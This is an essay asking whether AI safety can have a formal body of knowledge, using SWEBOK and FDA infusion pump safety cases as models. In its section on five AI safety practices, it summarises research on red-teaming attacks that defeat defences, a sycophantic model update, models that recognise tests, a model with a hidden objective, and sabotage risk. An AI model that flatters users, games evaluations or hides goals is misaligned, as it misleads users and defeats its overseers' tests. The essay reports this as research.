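# Whether AI safety can become a formal body of knowledge

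## What a body of knowledge is and who uses one

A body of knowledge is the agreed account of the concepts, methods and practices that people working in a field should know. Professions such as medicine, accounting and civil engineering each have one, and universities, examiners and courts rely on it. AI safety, the field that works to prevent or reduce harm from artificial intelligence systems, has none so far, though several groups have tried to start one since 2018. Engineers have written down parts of their own field as settled professional knowledge. Whether people can do the same for AI safety depends partly on what such an account has to contain and who would use it. Medical device software is a small, well-documented case.

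### The body of knowledge and its neighbours

An infusion pump delivers fluids, such as drugs or nutrients, into a patient's body in controlled amounts. A nurse or other trained user programs the rate and duration, and software runs the pump and sounds its alarms. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews these pumps before they go on sale. According to its *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* (2010), the FDA received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving infusion pumps between 2005 and 2009, and manufacturers carried out 87 recalls. The same document describes a fault called key bounce, in which one pump's software occasionally registered a single press of the zero key as two, so a nurse who typed 10 could have set the pump to 100.

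A programmer who writes software for such a pump should know how to filter out false key signals, review another programmer's code, and specify and test an alarm. That knowledge is spread across many papers, books and standards. The IEEE Computer Society's *SWEBOK Guide V4.0* (2024), short for Software Engineering Body of Knowledge, distinguishes the body of knowledge, which is found in the published literature, from the guide, which organises part of that literature and directs readers to it. SEBoK's *An Overview of the SWEBOK Guide* makes the same distinction for systems engineering, which has its own guide.

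The IEEE Computer Society set out to organise the generally accepted part of the field's knowledge, meaning the part that applies to most projects most of the time and whose value is widely agreed. The guide divides the field into 18 top-level subjects, called knowledge areas, which include software requirements, software testing and software security. Our pump programmer would find a compact account of testing there, but would have to follow its references to learn how to test an alarm properly.

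A textbook doesn't require such agreement, because a single author can write it and favour one method over its rivals. A curriculum is a university's choice of what students study and in what order. For example, a course for future device programmers might spend a term on testing and an afternoon on keypads.

A research agenda lists the open questions that people in a field want to answer. Infusion pump software has one too. The FDA, with researchers at the University of Pennsylvania and the Fraunhofer Center for Experimental Software Engineering in Maryland, set up the Generic Infusion Pump project to develop models and reference specifications that manufacturers could use to verify the safety of their pumps. The FDA's account of that research calls the methods for developing trusted software "well-known and readily available", but concedes that comprehensively testing a whole system is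 beyond the state of the art for all but the simplest systems. Settled knowledge and open problems can therefore concern the same device, and the boundary between them shifts over time. Static analysis, in which a computer searches source code for errors such as writing past the end of a block of memory, once required the world's fastest supercomputers. After desktop computers became fast enough, vendors began selling the tools to device makers.

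A standard is a published document of requirements or guidance, agreed through a recognised body, that people can use to check a piece of work. For example, ISO 14971, the standard on risk management for medical devices, applies to pumps. A regulator's guidance can look much like a standard but carries a different authority. The FDA's *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014) contains detailed recommendations on design, testing and paperwork. The FDA explains in the document that "should" means suggested or recommended, and that a manufacturer may take another approach if it satisfies the law.

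Certification is a statement by a recognised authority that a person, product or process meets stated criteria. Programmers usually earn it by passing an exam and showing some experience, but they are allowed to work without it. A licence is a government's permission to practise a profession. The FDA's clearance of a pump for sale is different from both. It applies to the device and gives no credential to the person who wrote the keypad code.

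### What exams, degrees and courts presuppose

An examiner who asks candidates how to prevent key bounce has to know which answers earn marks, which requires practitioners to agree already, at least to some extent, on what works. Accreditation, the process by which an outside body approves a degree programme, depends on the same agreement. McConnell and Tripp (1999), in *Professional Software Engineering*, say its purpose is to ensure that graduates start their careers with the knowledge they need to work effectively, which an accrediting body can judge only if somebody has already worked out what that knowledge is.

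Courts also need a body of knowledge to judge negligence. According to *Software Engineering Professional Practice*, a chapter in the previous edition of SWEBOK, engineers who fail to follow recommended practice fully and conscientiously may be held accountable for negligence. Because the suitability or safety of software is difficult to measure, a claimant can try to prove negligence by showing that the engineer did not take due care. The engineer can respond that the work followed standards and generally accepted practices.

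Suppose that key bounce in a pump gives a patient ten times the intended dose. A legal case may then depend largely on whether competent programmers normally guard against key bounce, which is far easier to establish when the practice is on record. This practice is on record in the FDA's guidance on pumps, which lists a failure of "key de-bounce prevention" among the potential causes of a wrong dose entry.

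A field can have a body of knowledge without exams, degrees or licences, but these mostly depend on a body of knowledge. An exam without agreed content, for example, would test little beyond the examiner's opinions. Standards are a partial exception, because committees draw on what practitioners already accept, and the finished standard then becomes part of what practitioners should know.

One of the five objectives of the IEEE Computer Society's guide, *Software Engineering Body of Knowledge (SWEBOK)*, is to provide a foundation for curricula and for certification and licensing materials. Its intended users include students, educators and trainers.

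### The Ford and Gibbs model of a mature profession

In 1996 Gary Ford and Norman Gibbs published *A Mature Profession of Software Engineering*, a report from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. They found that practitioners in medicine, law, engineering, accounting and other established professions follow a fairly similar path. A newcomer takes a degree, practises under supervision, obtains a certificate, a licence or both, and keeps learning afterwards. Institutions support this path by accrediting degrees, running professional societies and enforcing a code of ethics.

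Ford and Gibbs turned this into a model with eight components and graded each by how far it had developed. A component could be nonexistent, ad hoc, specific to the profession, or maturing. Maturing, the top grade, meant that a body within the profession had maintained the component for years. They judged software engineering immature. The table lists the eight components and the state of each in software engineering, as McConnell and Tripp described it three years later.

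| Component | In a mature profession | In software engineering, late 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial professional education | A university degree in the field | Computer science was still the usual degree; the first US undergraduate programme in software engineering dated from 1996 |
| Accreditation | An oversight body checks that degrees teach enough | Criteria existed from 1998, but accreditation had not begun |
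| Skills development | Practice before full responsibility, such as a US doctor's residency of about three years | Professional societies were still working out which knowledge mattered |
| Certification | Voluntary exams that show a minimum level of knowledge | The US had no programme for software engineering as such; the IEEE Computer Society began developing one in June 1999 |
| Licensing | Compulsory permission from a government authority | Texas issued licences from 1998, British Columbia and Ontario from 1999 |
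| Professional development | Continuing education throughout a career | IEEE standards served as a kind of practice standard |
| Professional societies | Exchange of knowledge at first, later the setting of criteria and discipline | The IEEE Computer Society and the Association for Computing Machinery had promoted the profession since 1993 |
| Code of ethics | Rules whose violation can cost a member the right to practise | The two societies adopted a joint code in 1998 |

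Several entries in the right-hand column date from after 1996. When Ford and Gibbs graded the profession that year, it had no accreditation criteria of its own, no Texas licence and no joint code of ethics, and its first American undergraduate programme was just starting.

The model's eight components do not include a body of knowledge. The model describes institutions without specifying how good or settled the knowledge they pass on is. McConnell and Tripp discuss the subject under skills development, where they ask what a professional software engineer needs to know. They call the project to define that knowledge "tremendously important" because it affects university curricula and the standards for licensing and certification exams. Both men were advising the project at the time, so they had reason to favor it, but at least four of the eight components (education, accreditation, certification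 and licensing) do need agreed content before they can operate.

### Safety-critical engineering

Pump programmers also draw on system safety, a field that cuts across the professions and treats safety as a property of a whole system, including its people and organisations. It applies to safety-critical systems, such as flight control software and infusion pumps, whose failure can kill or injure people or cause comparable harm. Engineers who build these systems start by looking for hazards, which are conditions or events that can lead to harm. The FDA sorts the hazards of an infusion pump into four groups: delivery errors, the wrong therapy, biological or chemical contamination, and traumatic injury such as a burn or an electric shock. The manufacturer then looks for their causes. The agency's sample tables include a kinked tube that blocks the line, an alarm that nobody can silence because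 a programmer set its priority incorrectly, and warnings that appear so often that the nurse stops reading them. The analysis includes the nurse because the FDA counts the user, the patient, the network and the surroundings as parts of the pump system.

For each hazard, the engineers set requirements that prevent or control it. To guard against key bounce, they might require the software to ignore a second signal from the same key within a small fraction of a second. They then use tests, analysis and expert opinion to gather evidence that the finished pump meets the requirements. This evidence goes into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The FDA divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim might be that the pump delivers the dose the nurse entered, and the evidence might include records of keypad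 tests. The argument explains why those records are enough to support the claim. Broad claims rest on layers of narrower ones, so the FDA suggests a traceability analysis, which shows that every hazardous situation has at least one control and that the manufacturer has checked every control in the final design. It also recommends a separate argument that the hazard analysis is complete, because a hazard that nobody identified is unlikely to have a control. The manufacturer submits all this to the agency, which decides whether the new pump is as safe and effective as one already legally on the market. Reviewers also check the arguments against data from pumps in service.

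### AI safety

AI safety draws on both machine learning research and safety engineering. Much of its current work concerns general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task, such as the large language models behind chatbots and agents. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of these systems into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which include effects on labour markets. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes machine learning research on adversarial robustness (how well a model withstands inputs that an attacker has altered), interpretability (how a model's internal computations produce its outputs), tests for dangerous capabilities, and scalable oversight (ways to supervise systems whose knowledge or abilities exceed the supervisor's). Safety engineering contributes hazard analysis,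 risk management and the safety case. Some researchers now regard AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini reject that view, as part of a wider dispute over how to define the field. Risk management at AI companies often takes the form of a frontier AI safety framework, a developer's plan for managing risks as its models become more capable. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). These risk management practices are largely voluntary, but a few jurisdictions have begun to make some of them legal requirements.

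## How software engineering decided what was generally accepted

The IEEE Computer Society began work on its guide, SWEBOK, in 1998 with the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), another large computing society. The editors had decades of books, papers and standards to choose from and wanted only the part that a competent software engineer should know. They needed a test for what belonged in the guide and a way to find out whether the profession agreed with their choices.

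### The acceptance test

The trial version of the IEEE Computer Society's *Guide to the Software Engineering Body of Knowledge* (2001) sorted knowledge into three categories and included only generally accepted knowledge, which IEEE defines as "established traditional practices recommended by many organizations". The editors left out specialised knowledge, which suits only certain types of software, because it did not apply generally enough. They also left out advanced or research knowledge, meaning practices that only some organisations have tried and ideas that researchers are still developing, because it was not mature enough.

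For a fuller definition, they borrowed the wording of the Project Management Institute, an association of project managers that has its own guide. Under this definition, knowledge is generally accepted if it is relevant to most projects and people in the field widely agree that it is valuable and works.

A practice can meet one condition and fail the other. Device programmers agree that filtering out false key signals prevents key bounce in an infusion pump, but most software projects have no keypad, so the filter counts as specialised knowledge. If most software companies judged their programmers by how many lines of code they wrote, the practice would be common, but many engineers would deny that it had any value, since a good programmer can often solve a problem with less code. Such a common but disputed practice would be left out of the guide under the Project Management Institute's wording,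 but might qualify under IEEE's brief definition as a traditional practice that many organisations recommend.

Neither definition requires an experiment. Engineers may agree on a practice because trials have shown that it reduces faults or because their teachers and employers always used it, and either would satisfy the definitions. In Version 4 of the guide, the IEEE Computer Society quotes a newer wording from the Project Management Institute that requires consensus about "value and usefulness" instead of effectiveness. This requirement is arguably weaker, because a practice can be useful without improving the software, for example by satisfying a customer's auditors.

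In a second definition, *The Guide to the Software Engineering Body of Knowledge* (Bourque, Dupuis and colleagues, 1999) counts knowledge as generally accepted if it belongs in the study material for a licensing exam that a graduate would take after four years of work. The editors conceded that this criterion fits the American system best. An engineer has to know the accepted practices but does not have to use them all on every project. In part of the guide, the editors also tried to predict what the field would accept in three to five years.

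The trial version does not cover specific programming languages, relational databases or networks, although software engineers need to know about them. The editors reasoned that particular technologies change much faster than the workforce. An engineer who moved from Fortran to C++ would need different techniques to keep track of a system's versions, but the purpose would be the same.

### Strawman, Stoneman and Ironman

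In 1993 the governing bodies of the two societies passed motions on making software engineering a profession. A joint task force spent 1994 to 1996 discussing how to define the field's knowledge, and concluded that any reasonable method would be expensive. The IEEE Computer Society eventually hired a research laboratory at the Université du Québec à Montréal to manage the project full time.

The project had three phases, which the editors named Strawman, Stoneman and Ironman. Strawman was a prototype that showed how a guide might be organised, and the team finished it within nine months. The people who wrote the field's three best-selling textbooks advised on its structure. In the Stoneman phase, specialists wrote chapters on ten knowledge areas: requirements, design, construction, testing, maintenance, configuration management (keeping track of a system's versions), engineering management,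 engineering process, tools and methods, and quality.

Reviewers examined these chapters in three cycles. In the first, which ended in April 1999, 34 experts considered whether the breakdown of topics within each area was sound. About 200 people took part in the second, which ended that October. The editors grouped these reviewers by viewpoint, such as practitioner, educator or policymaker, and asked them to answer a detailed questionnaire on each area. The reviewers sent back 5,000 comments. In the third cycle, 378 professionals from 41 countries considered whether the guide was coherent as a whole, and sent close to 3,500 more. *SWEBOK Guide An Overview of Trial Usages in the Field of Education* (Dupuis, Bourque and Abran, 2003) gives rounded totals of 8,000 comments and close to 500 reviewers from over 40 countries. The next edition of the guide gives 9,000 comments. The editors published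 the comments online, along with what they had done about each one from the second cycle.

The reviews did not produce agreement on everything. Bourque and colleagues included component integration, or building systems from ready-made parts, in the 1999 draft. The editors left it out of the ten areas in 2001 because they had found no consensus on which books and papers to cite, but they printed a proposed outline in an appendix in case a consensus emerged. Human-computer interfaces, which they called important, also lacked an agreed set of references. A guide to the literature also needs agreement on what to cite, and for a young subject this may be harder to reach than agreement that the subject is important.

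The trial version came out in 2001, and the Ironman phase began with about two years of trial use. The editors had predicted thousands of participants by the end of this phase. According to the IEEE Computer Society's *Guide to the Software Engineering Body of Knowledge* (2004), 573 people from 55 countries registered for a web survey, but only 124 reviewers commented. Trial use still led the editors to improve three chapters. Practitioners had found the construction chapter hard to apply, the management chapter too close to general management, and the quality chapter an awkward mix of two subjects. The society's governors approved the revised guide in February 2004.

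### Kaner's count

The editors held that such a guide could be legitimate only with "broad participation and agreement by all significant sectors" of the community. Cem Kaner, a software engineering professor and lawyer with almost 20 years' experience in commercial software, thought they had fallen far short of this. In *Software Engineering's "Body of Knowledge"* (2003), he counted just over 300 votes for the draft out of about 340. ACM had left the project by then.

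The editors' totals and Kaner's measure different things. Eight thousand comments show that many people read the drafts closely, but not that they agreed with them, because a comment can be an objection and, according to Kaner, many participants voiced deep criticisms. The 2004 edition lists Kaner among its reviewers, so the participant count includes at least one person who wanted the society to abandon the project.

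The ballot is better evidence of agreement, since almost nine in ten voters said yes. Kaner complained that so few people voted, but how the voters were selected is a bigger problem than how many there were. A random sample of 340 software engineers would have been enough to estimate the whole profession's opinion to within about five percentage points. These voters, however, had chosen to take part in the project, and engineers who thought it misguided had good reason to stay away. Kaner had stayed away for years, having decided that the document had little merit and that comments would not change it.

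Kaner also questioned the voters' motives. Some were trainers who could earn money from exam courses, and some worked for contractors who profited when customers demanded elaborate documentation. Kaner acknowledged that others were experienced and had no conflict of interest, but did not estimate the size of each group, so we can't tell whether vested interests changed the result.

A vote on a whole document is also weak evidence that voters accepted any one practice in it. Someone who liked nine chapters and rejected the tenth had to accept or refuse them all. The ballot on Version 3 in November 2013 had the same limitation. Members of the society voted 259 to 5 to send the manuscript forward to formatting and publication, which they could do without agreeing that every practice in it works.

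The questionnaires came closer to the acceptance test. According to IEEE, invited practitioners answer about 14 questions at one stage of review on how relevant and useful a draft chapter is. Relevance is close to the test's first condition, and usefulness to its second. But the practitioners assess the chapter as a whole, so their answers don't show whether each piece of knowledge in it meets the test.

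### The charge of document-heavy methods

Kaner's main complaint about the guide's content was its treatment of testing, quality and metrics. Kaner considered the recommended practices bureaucratic, tedious, document-heavy and unlikely to succeed in commercial software, and said that enthusiasts had promoted them for years but most practitioners had declined to adopt them. If so, the practices failed both conditions, because engineers neither used them widely nor agreed that they worked. Kaner feared that licensing exams and malpractice suits would now force them on the profession.

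Ray (2015) makes a related objection, asking whether game developers, web developers and AI researchers need the same practices. Ray suspects that the guide reflects the habits of contractors for the US Department of Defense. The membership of the project's Industrial Advisory Board gives this some support. The board helped pay for the project, approved its plans and oversaw its reviews, and it included people from Boeing, Raytheon and MITRE, which all do defence work. But it also included people from commercial software companies, such as SAP and Rational, and from government research agencies. The editors conceded in 2001 that their reviewers might not represent every industry.

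Part of Ray's objection does not apply, because the editors asked all engineers only to know the same practices, not to use them. But the editors also said that this knowledge applied to most projects. Their reviews could not confirm this, because they did not measure what share of the world's software projects resembled a defence contract and what share resembled a web application.

The guide took a long time to catch up with agile methods, the main rivals to document-heavy ones, but it didn't fix the older methods in place for good, as Kaner feared it would. An agile team shows working software to the customer in short, repeated cycles and adjusts its plans as it goes. A group of programmers published the Agile Manifesto in 2001, the year of the guide's trial version. In Version 4, which appeared in 2024, the editors worked agile methods into almost every knowledge area, along with DevOps,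 which joins the development of software to its day-to-day operation. Looking three to five years ahead does not seem to have helped much.

The requirements chapter of Version 4 still defends documents because engineers who maintain a program often did not write it. They can run the code to find out what it does, but they need a record to know what it was supposed to do.

### Version 4 and its reception

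The IEEE Computer Society approved Version 4 in October 2024. The editors added three knowledge areas to the 15 in Version 3: software architecture, software engineering operations and software security. *Envisioning software engineer training needs in the digital era* (Washizaki, Sanchez-Segura and colleagues, 2023) explains the additions. Architecture became a separate area because systems had grown larger and more complex. Operations became one because engineers increasingly ran the software they had built. Security, which Version 3 had described only briefly under computing foundations, became one because almost every system now connects to others. In Version 4, machine learning appears mostly in the chapter on computing foundations, with short passages elsewhere, including one on securing systems that use it.

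About 130 people reviewed the new version and sent over 1,300 comments, far fewer than in 1999. Two of the society's boards then voted to approve it. The approval record doesn't include a members' ballot like the one in 2013. A lightly revised edition, Version 4.0a, followed in September 2025, and the society is now recruiting reviewers for Version 5.

Educators have been the most visible users from the start. When Dupuis and colleagues searched the web for the guide's acronym in March 2003, roughly 60% of the results concerned education. *A Framework to Evaluate Software Engineering Program Using SWEBOK Version 4* (Zarour, Alenezi and Akour, 2025) uses the new edition to assess degree programmes. The maintainers of SFIA, an international framework of digital skills, have linked their skill descriptions to the guide's knowledge areas, though they call the link loose. These uses show that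 people find the guide convenient as a map of the field, but not that its readers build better software.

Another complaint is that the guide collects phrases, opinions and very brief examples, which may help someone sound knowledgeable but won't help them do the work. Defenders usually reply that the knowledge is in the books and papers the guide cites, and that each chapter has a table matching topics to references. That reply addresses the complaint about brevity, but a further objection is that the cited literature may also contain little tested knowledge, because the editors chose references for their authority and coverage of the topics, not for the strength of their experiments.

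### Five AI safety practices

We can apply the same two conditions to AI safety, but the first depends on what counts as "most projects". A company that builds a customer service chatbot on another company's model will never train a model itself, so if every such product counts as a project, hardly any AI safety practice would apply to most projects. The table below is therefore limited to companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models. Nobody has polled the field on these five practices, so the entries are judgements based on published evidence.

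| Practice | Common among leading developers? | Agreed to work? | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing by simulated attackers before release | Yes | Yes for finding faults, no for showing that none remain | Generally accepted, for finding faults |
| Training on human feedback | Yes | Yes for making models helpful, disputed for making them reliably safe | None of the three: common but disputed |
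| Evaluation for dangerous capabilities | Partly | Partly | Specialised, with methods still developing |
| Interpretability methods | In research, less often in release decisions | No | Advanced or research |
| Safety cases | Rarely in full | Not yet for AI | Advanced or research in AI, established in some other industries |

**Simulated attackers.** Testers try to make a model break its rules before the public can, a practice often called red teaming. It easily meets the breadth condition. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required adversarial testing of the general-purpose models that it classes as posing systemic risk. There is also good evidence that the practice finds faults. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports on a public competition in which participants launched 1.8 million attacks on 22 AI agents. More than 60,000 of the attacks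 made an agent violate its policies.

A test in which no attack succeeds is much harder to interpret. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 12 published defences, most of which had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The earlier tests had mainly shown that weak attackers fail. A guide could therefore list red teaming as an accepted way to find faults, provided it also warned that a clean result does not prove safety.

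To train a model with human feedback, developers collect people's ratings of its answers and train it to produce answers that people would rate highly. Most leading chatbots have had some version of this training, often with ratings from other AI models as well. It makes them more helpful and more likely to refuse harmful requests. But people sometimes rate bad answers highly. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because the model had begun to flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. The company said in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

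A deeper uncertainty is whether good behaviour in training carries over to situations that the training did not cover. This carry-over, called generalisation, matters for every kind of alignment training, which aims to give a model the conduct its developers intend. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), published by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to give good advice to people facing ethical dilemmas. They then tested the models on fictional scenarios in which the model itself faced the dilemma, and misbehaviour fell almost to zero. Training on stories about well-behaved AI systems also helped, as did training on documents about the constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

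The same experiments included a more obvious approach, training the models on scenarios much like those in the test. The models' test scores improved, but their behaviour in separate audits did not. A developer who looked only at the test would have concluded that the training worked. This is awkward for a body of knowledge, because practitioners could easily form a consensus around a method based on scores like these.

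Jack Lindsey is less hopeful in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues found that certain kinds of training carry over in certain tests, while Lindsey describes how such training often turns out. Together they suggest that the choice of training material matters a lot and that researchers can't yet predict reliably which choices will work. Neither publication is mainly about human ratings, but the same uncertainty applies to them. Like judging programmers by lines of code, training on human feedback is common practice, but that doesn't show that it achieves what safety requires.

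Dangerous-capability evaluations measure whether a model could, for example, help a novice make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. The non-profit Future of Life Institute found in its *AI Safety Index* (July 2025) that only three of seven leading companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, reported substantive testing of this kind. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

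It is less certain that the results are trustworthy, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell records of tests from records of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Later models are more capable, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, reliable testing before release has become harder for this reason. A high score on a dangerous task is still strong evidence that the model has the ability, but a low score is weaker evidence that it lacks it.

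Interpretability methods, which study a model's internal computations, have had some successes. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. Three teams found it using interpretability along with other techniques, such as searching the training data. The fourth team could only converse with the model, and it failed. The result shows that greater access helps, but it doesn't isolate what interpretability contributed.

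In the same month, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) published *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*. They tested whether sparse autoencoders, a popular tool that breaks a model's internal activity into parts that people can more easily understand, could help detect harmful intent in users' requests. A linear probe, a much simpler method that looks for a single pattern in the same activity, did better, and the team reduced its work on sparse autoencoders. A future guide might accept probes for some purposes well before it accepts interpretability as a whole. The acceptance test works better when applied to a specific method with a specific use than to a whole research field.

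**Safety cases.** Makers of infusion pumps already submit safety cases to the FDA, but AI developers have only begun to write comparable arguments. *An Alignment Safety Case Sketch Based on Debate* (Buhl et al., 2025) outlines how a developer might argue that a model trained through debates between AI systems is safe. It is called a sketch because several steps depend on unfinished research. Later that year, Anthropic argued in a pilot report that the risk of Claude Opus 4, a model already in use, sabotaging people's work was very low but not negligible. METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed the argument. One company's pilot falls far short of "most projects", and a well-reviewed argument about one model can't show that the method reduces harm. Safety cases for AI therefore currently belong with advanced knowledge, even though engineers in other industries have used them for decades.

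## What a body of knowledge for AI safety would have to cover

The table of five practices covered only companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models. An editor covering all of AI safety would also have to decide whether to write for engineers who build self-driving cars, auditors who check hiring software, and officials who draft rules for AI companies. Researchers disagree about which of these people count as working in AI safety. Despite this, one group sought agreement on a map of the whole field, and another wrote guidance for a narrower part of it.

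### What counts as AI safety

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini distinguish three conceptions of AI safety. They favour the Safety Conception, under which a research project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and use of AI systems. Under the Engineering Conception, AI safety is a branch of safety engineering, so a project belongs to the extent that it applies that field's methods, such as hazard identification and risk analysis, to AI. Under the Catastrophic Conception, AI safety deals only or mainly with catastrophic harm from future systems.

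Many researchers would accept the Safety Conception, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the field often works as though it were false. Research on bias, misinformation and privacy clearly aims to reduce harm, yet people in AI safety often treat it as marginal.

The Safety Conception is broad, but it excludes work that does not aim to reduce harm. A political theorist who asks whether a government may legitimately leave a decision to an algorithm is not necessarily trying to reduce harm. The same goes for a project on new forms of political representation, or one that explains a decision to a rejected applicant simply because the applicant is owed an explanation.

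Suppose an employer's software ranks job applicants and marks women down because the employer has mostly hired men. Research to fix this counts as AI safety under the Safety Conception. It can also count under the Engineering Conception, since an engineer could treat an unfair ranking as a hazard and trace its causes, as a pump manufacturer does with a wrong dose. But the engineer would first need to know which rankings are unfair, and scholars dispute whether fairness in AI can be measured. Harding and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge that this dispute also affects their own definition of AI safety, which often excludes work that questions whether an outcome is harmful or measurable.

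To deal with the risk that a self-driving car misreads a stop sign, engineers can set a requirement for how reliably it recognises signs, test it in rain and at dusk, and look for ways to limit the damage when recognition fails. The Safety and Engineering Conceptions both include this work. Under the Catastrophic Conception, it would count as AI safety only if someone argued that the lessons carry over to more dangerous future systems. Two papers could then report similar experiments and only one would qualify, because it included a paragraph about future systems, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini call gatekeeping.

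A model could deceive its testers by behaving well only when it detects a test. The Engineering Conception covers less of the work on this problem than the Safety Conception does. Building a better test is clearly engineering, but part of the worry comes from theoretical work on instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would all benefit from acquiring resources. Philosophers developed much of this argument without engineering methods, so the Engineering Conception leaves it out. It also leaves out proposals to license models according to the computing power used to train them. According to Harding and Kirk-Giannini, traditional safety engineering has no analogue for harm from autonomous AI agents.

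These cases suggest that the two conceptions differ more in the kinds of knowledge they include than in the systems they cover. An editor using the Engineering Conception could write about all three systems but would have to omit some of the theory and policy.

*AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of peer-reviewed research, offers some support for the engineering view. The reviewers mapped which terms appeared together in papers' titles and abstracts, and concluded that AI safety is a natural extension of traditional technological safety. The largest of the four clusters they found concerned people and society, with terms such as trust, accountability and safety assurance. Shared vocabulary is fairly weak evidence about method, because two fields can use the same terms and still work differently. A review of peer-reviewed papers will also miss theoretical work that circulates as blog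 posts and reports, where the engineering view has the most trouble.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend the Safety Conception on the grounds that it explains what familiar kinds of AI safety research have in common and would help to reduce harm. For the first point, they observe that language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in their training text. A boundary between social and catastrophic harm would separate two problems that have the same cause.

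To make the practical point, they imagine three research communities, each organised around one of the conceptions. The broad community chooses projects by how much harm they are expected to prevent, while the other two automatically give low priority to anything outside their limits and so miss some good projects. The comparison somewhat favours the broad community because it assumes that people can estimate which projects will prevent the most harm. If they can't, a smaller group with shared methods might achieve more. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also address the worry that catastrophic risks would get less attention. They reply that work on these risks would lose its automatic priority but would still come first if it prevented more harm than the alternatives.

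An editor convinced by all this would still need another test for what to include. Harding and Kirk-Giannini sort research projects by their aims, but a body of knowledge consists of findings and methods, which don't have aims. Both a safety researcher and a colleague who only wants the model to run faster could use a technique for reading its internal activity. The software engineering guide instead covers what a competent engineer should know, so it has a single kind of reader. But the hiring auditor, the car engineer and the model tester have different jobs, and one account of generally accepted knowledge might not serve all three.

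### Four meanings of "safe"

Even if people agreed that AI safety is about harm, they could still disagree about when a system is safe. In January 2023 the Center for Advancing Safety of Machine Intelligence at Northwestern University held a workshop on what prevents people from defining safety in AI. The participants included AI researchers, lawyers and safety engineers from other fields. *Toward a Safety Science in Artificial Intelligence*, by Einarsson, Azzo and Hammond, sets out the conclusions.

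They write that a safe aircraft reaches its destination, keeps its passengers unharmed and doesn't hurt the environment. They give four possible definitions of a safe AI system: it causes no harm, it does more good than harm, it causes less harm than the system it replaces, or it could cause less harm than that system in future.

A fleet of self-driving cars that injures half as many people per mile as human drivers do is unsafe if safety means causing no harm, but safe if it means causing less harm than what the fleet replaces. A prototype that injures more people than human drivers do could still meet the most lenient definition if someone expects it to improve. The FDA can compare a new infusion pump with one already on the market because the older pump does the same job. A chatbot often has no such predecessor, since it might replace a doctor's advice for one user and a search engine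 for another.

The workshop participants decided to list types of harm rather than keep looking for a definition of a safe system. Einarsson and colleagues sort harms by who suffers them. Car crashes are an example of harms to individuals, and they usually attribute such harms to bugs or oversights in development. A hiring tool that discriminates against women harms a group, usually because of biased training data, and people who know the subject can sometimes spot the bias before development starts. Harms to society, such as mass misinformation, more often come from systems that work as intended but reach so many people that small effects add up.

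After identifying harms, the AI community would work out which kinds of system tend to cause them, then quantify the harms. The workshop agreed that the scale of a system matters as much as its direct effect on each person. One user feeling worse about their body after scrolling through social media may seem minor, but the effect no longer seems minor when it reaches millions of users. The remaining steps are to remedy existing harms and prevent new ones, perhaps through audits like those of Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical goods and whose mark buyers look for. Einarsson and colleagues call these last steps largely speculative for now.

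A catalogue like this could fill part of a body of knowledge, just as the FDA's tables of pump hazards help manufacturers. But the pump tables cover one kind of machine with one purpose. A catalogue of harms sorted by victim also has no obvious place for the deceptive model. The deception is a hazard, but if the model behaves well only under test, it may not have harmed anyone yet, and the harm it eventually causes could fall on an individual, a group or a whole society. A database of past incidents, one of the workshop's main sources, wouldn't include the model until something went wrong. The other source, advice from safety workers in older fields, might help more, though only where those workers have dealt with a similar problem.

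### The AI Safety Landscape

The Future of Life Institute had its own map of AI safety research, but the organisers of a workshop in Macao in August 2019 wanted one that the whole field could accept. The workshop ran alongside IJCAI, a large international AI conference. According to the call for papers, EasyChair's *AISafety 2019* (2019), the organisers kept the second day for the AI Safety Landscape, with invited talks, panels and position papers of two to four pages. They wanted to cover both present-day systems and more capable future ones.

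The Landscape's organisers had a practical reason to bring AI safety researchers together with engineers who test and assure autonomous systems. The engineers form a much larger and more established research community. The speaker in *Talk: Key Issues in Near-Term AI Safety Research* says that until recently the two communities had paid very little attention to each other's closely related work, and credits joint workshops with helping to connect them. The organisers came from both communities and included Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute, Mauricio Castillo-Effen of the aerospace and arms company Lockheed Martin, and John McDermid, a safety engineer at the University of York.

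In *AI Safety Landscape*, a set of slides on the first two workshops, Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues wrote that they hoped to produce a series of reports on the subfields people should know about, covering the needs, challenges, practices and gaps in each. This map of the field could then grow into something more formal, "such as a body of knowledge". They would focus on generally accepted knowledge, which they defined as knowledge that applies to most AI safety problems.

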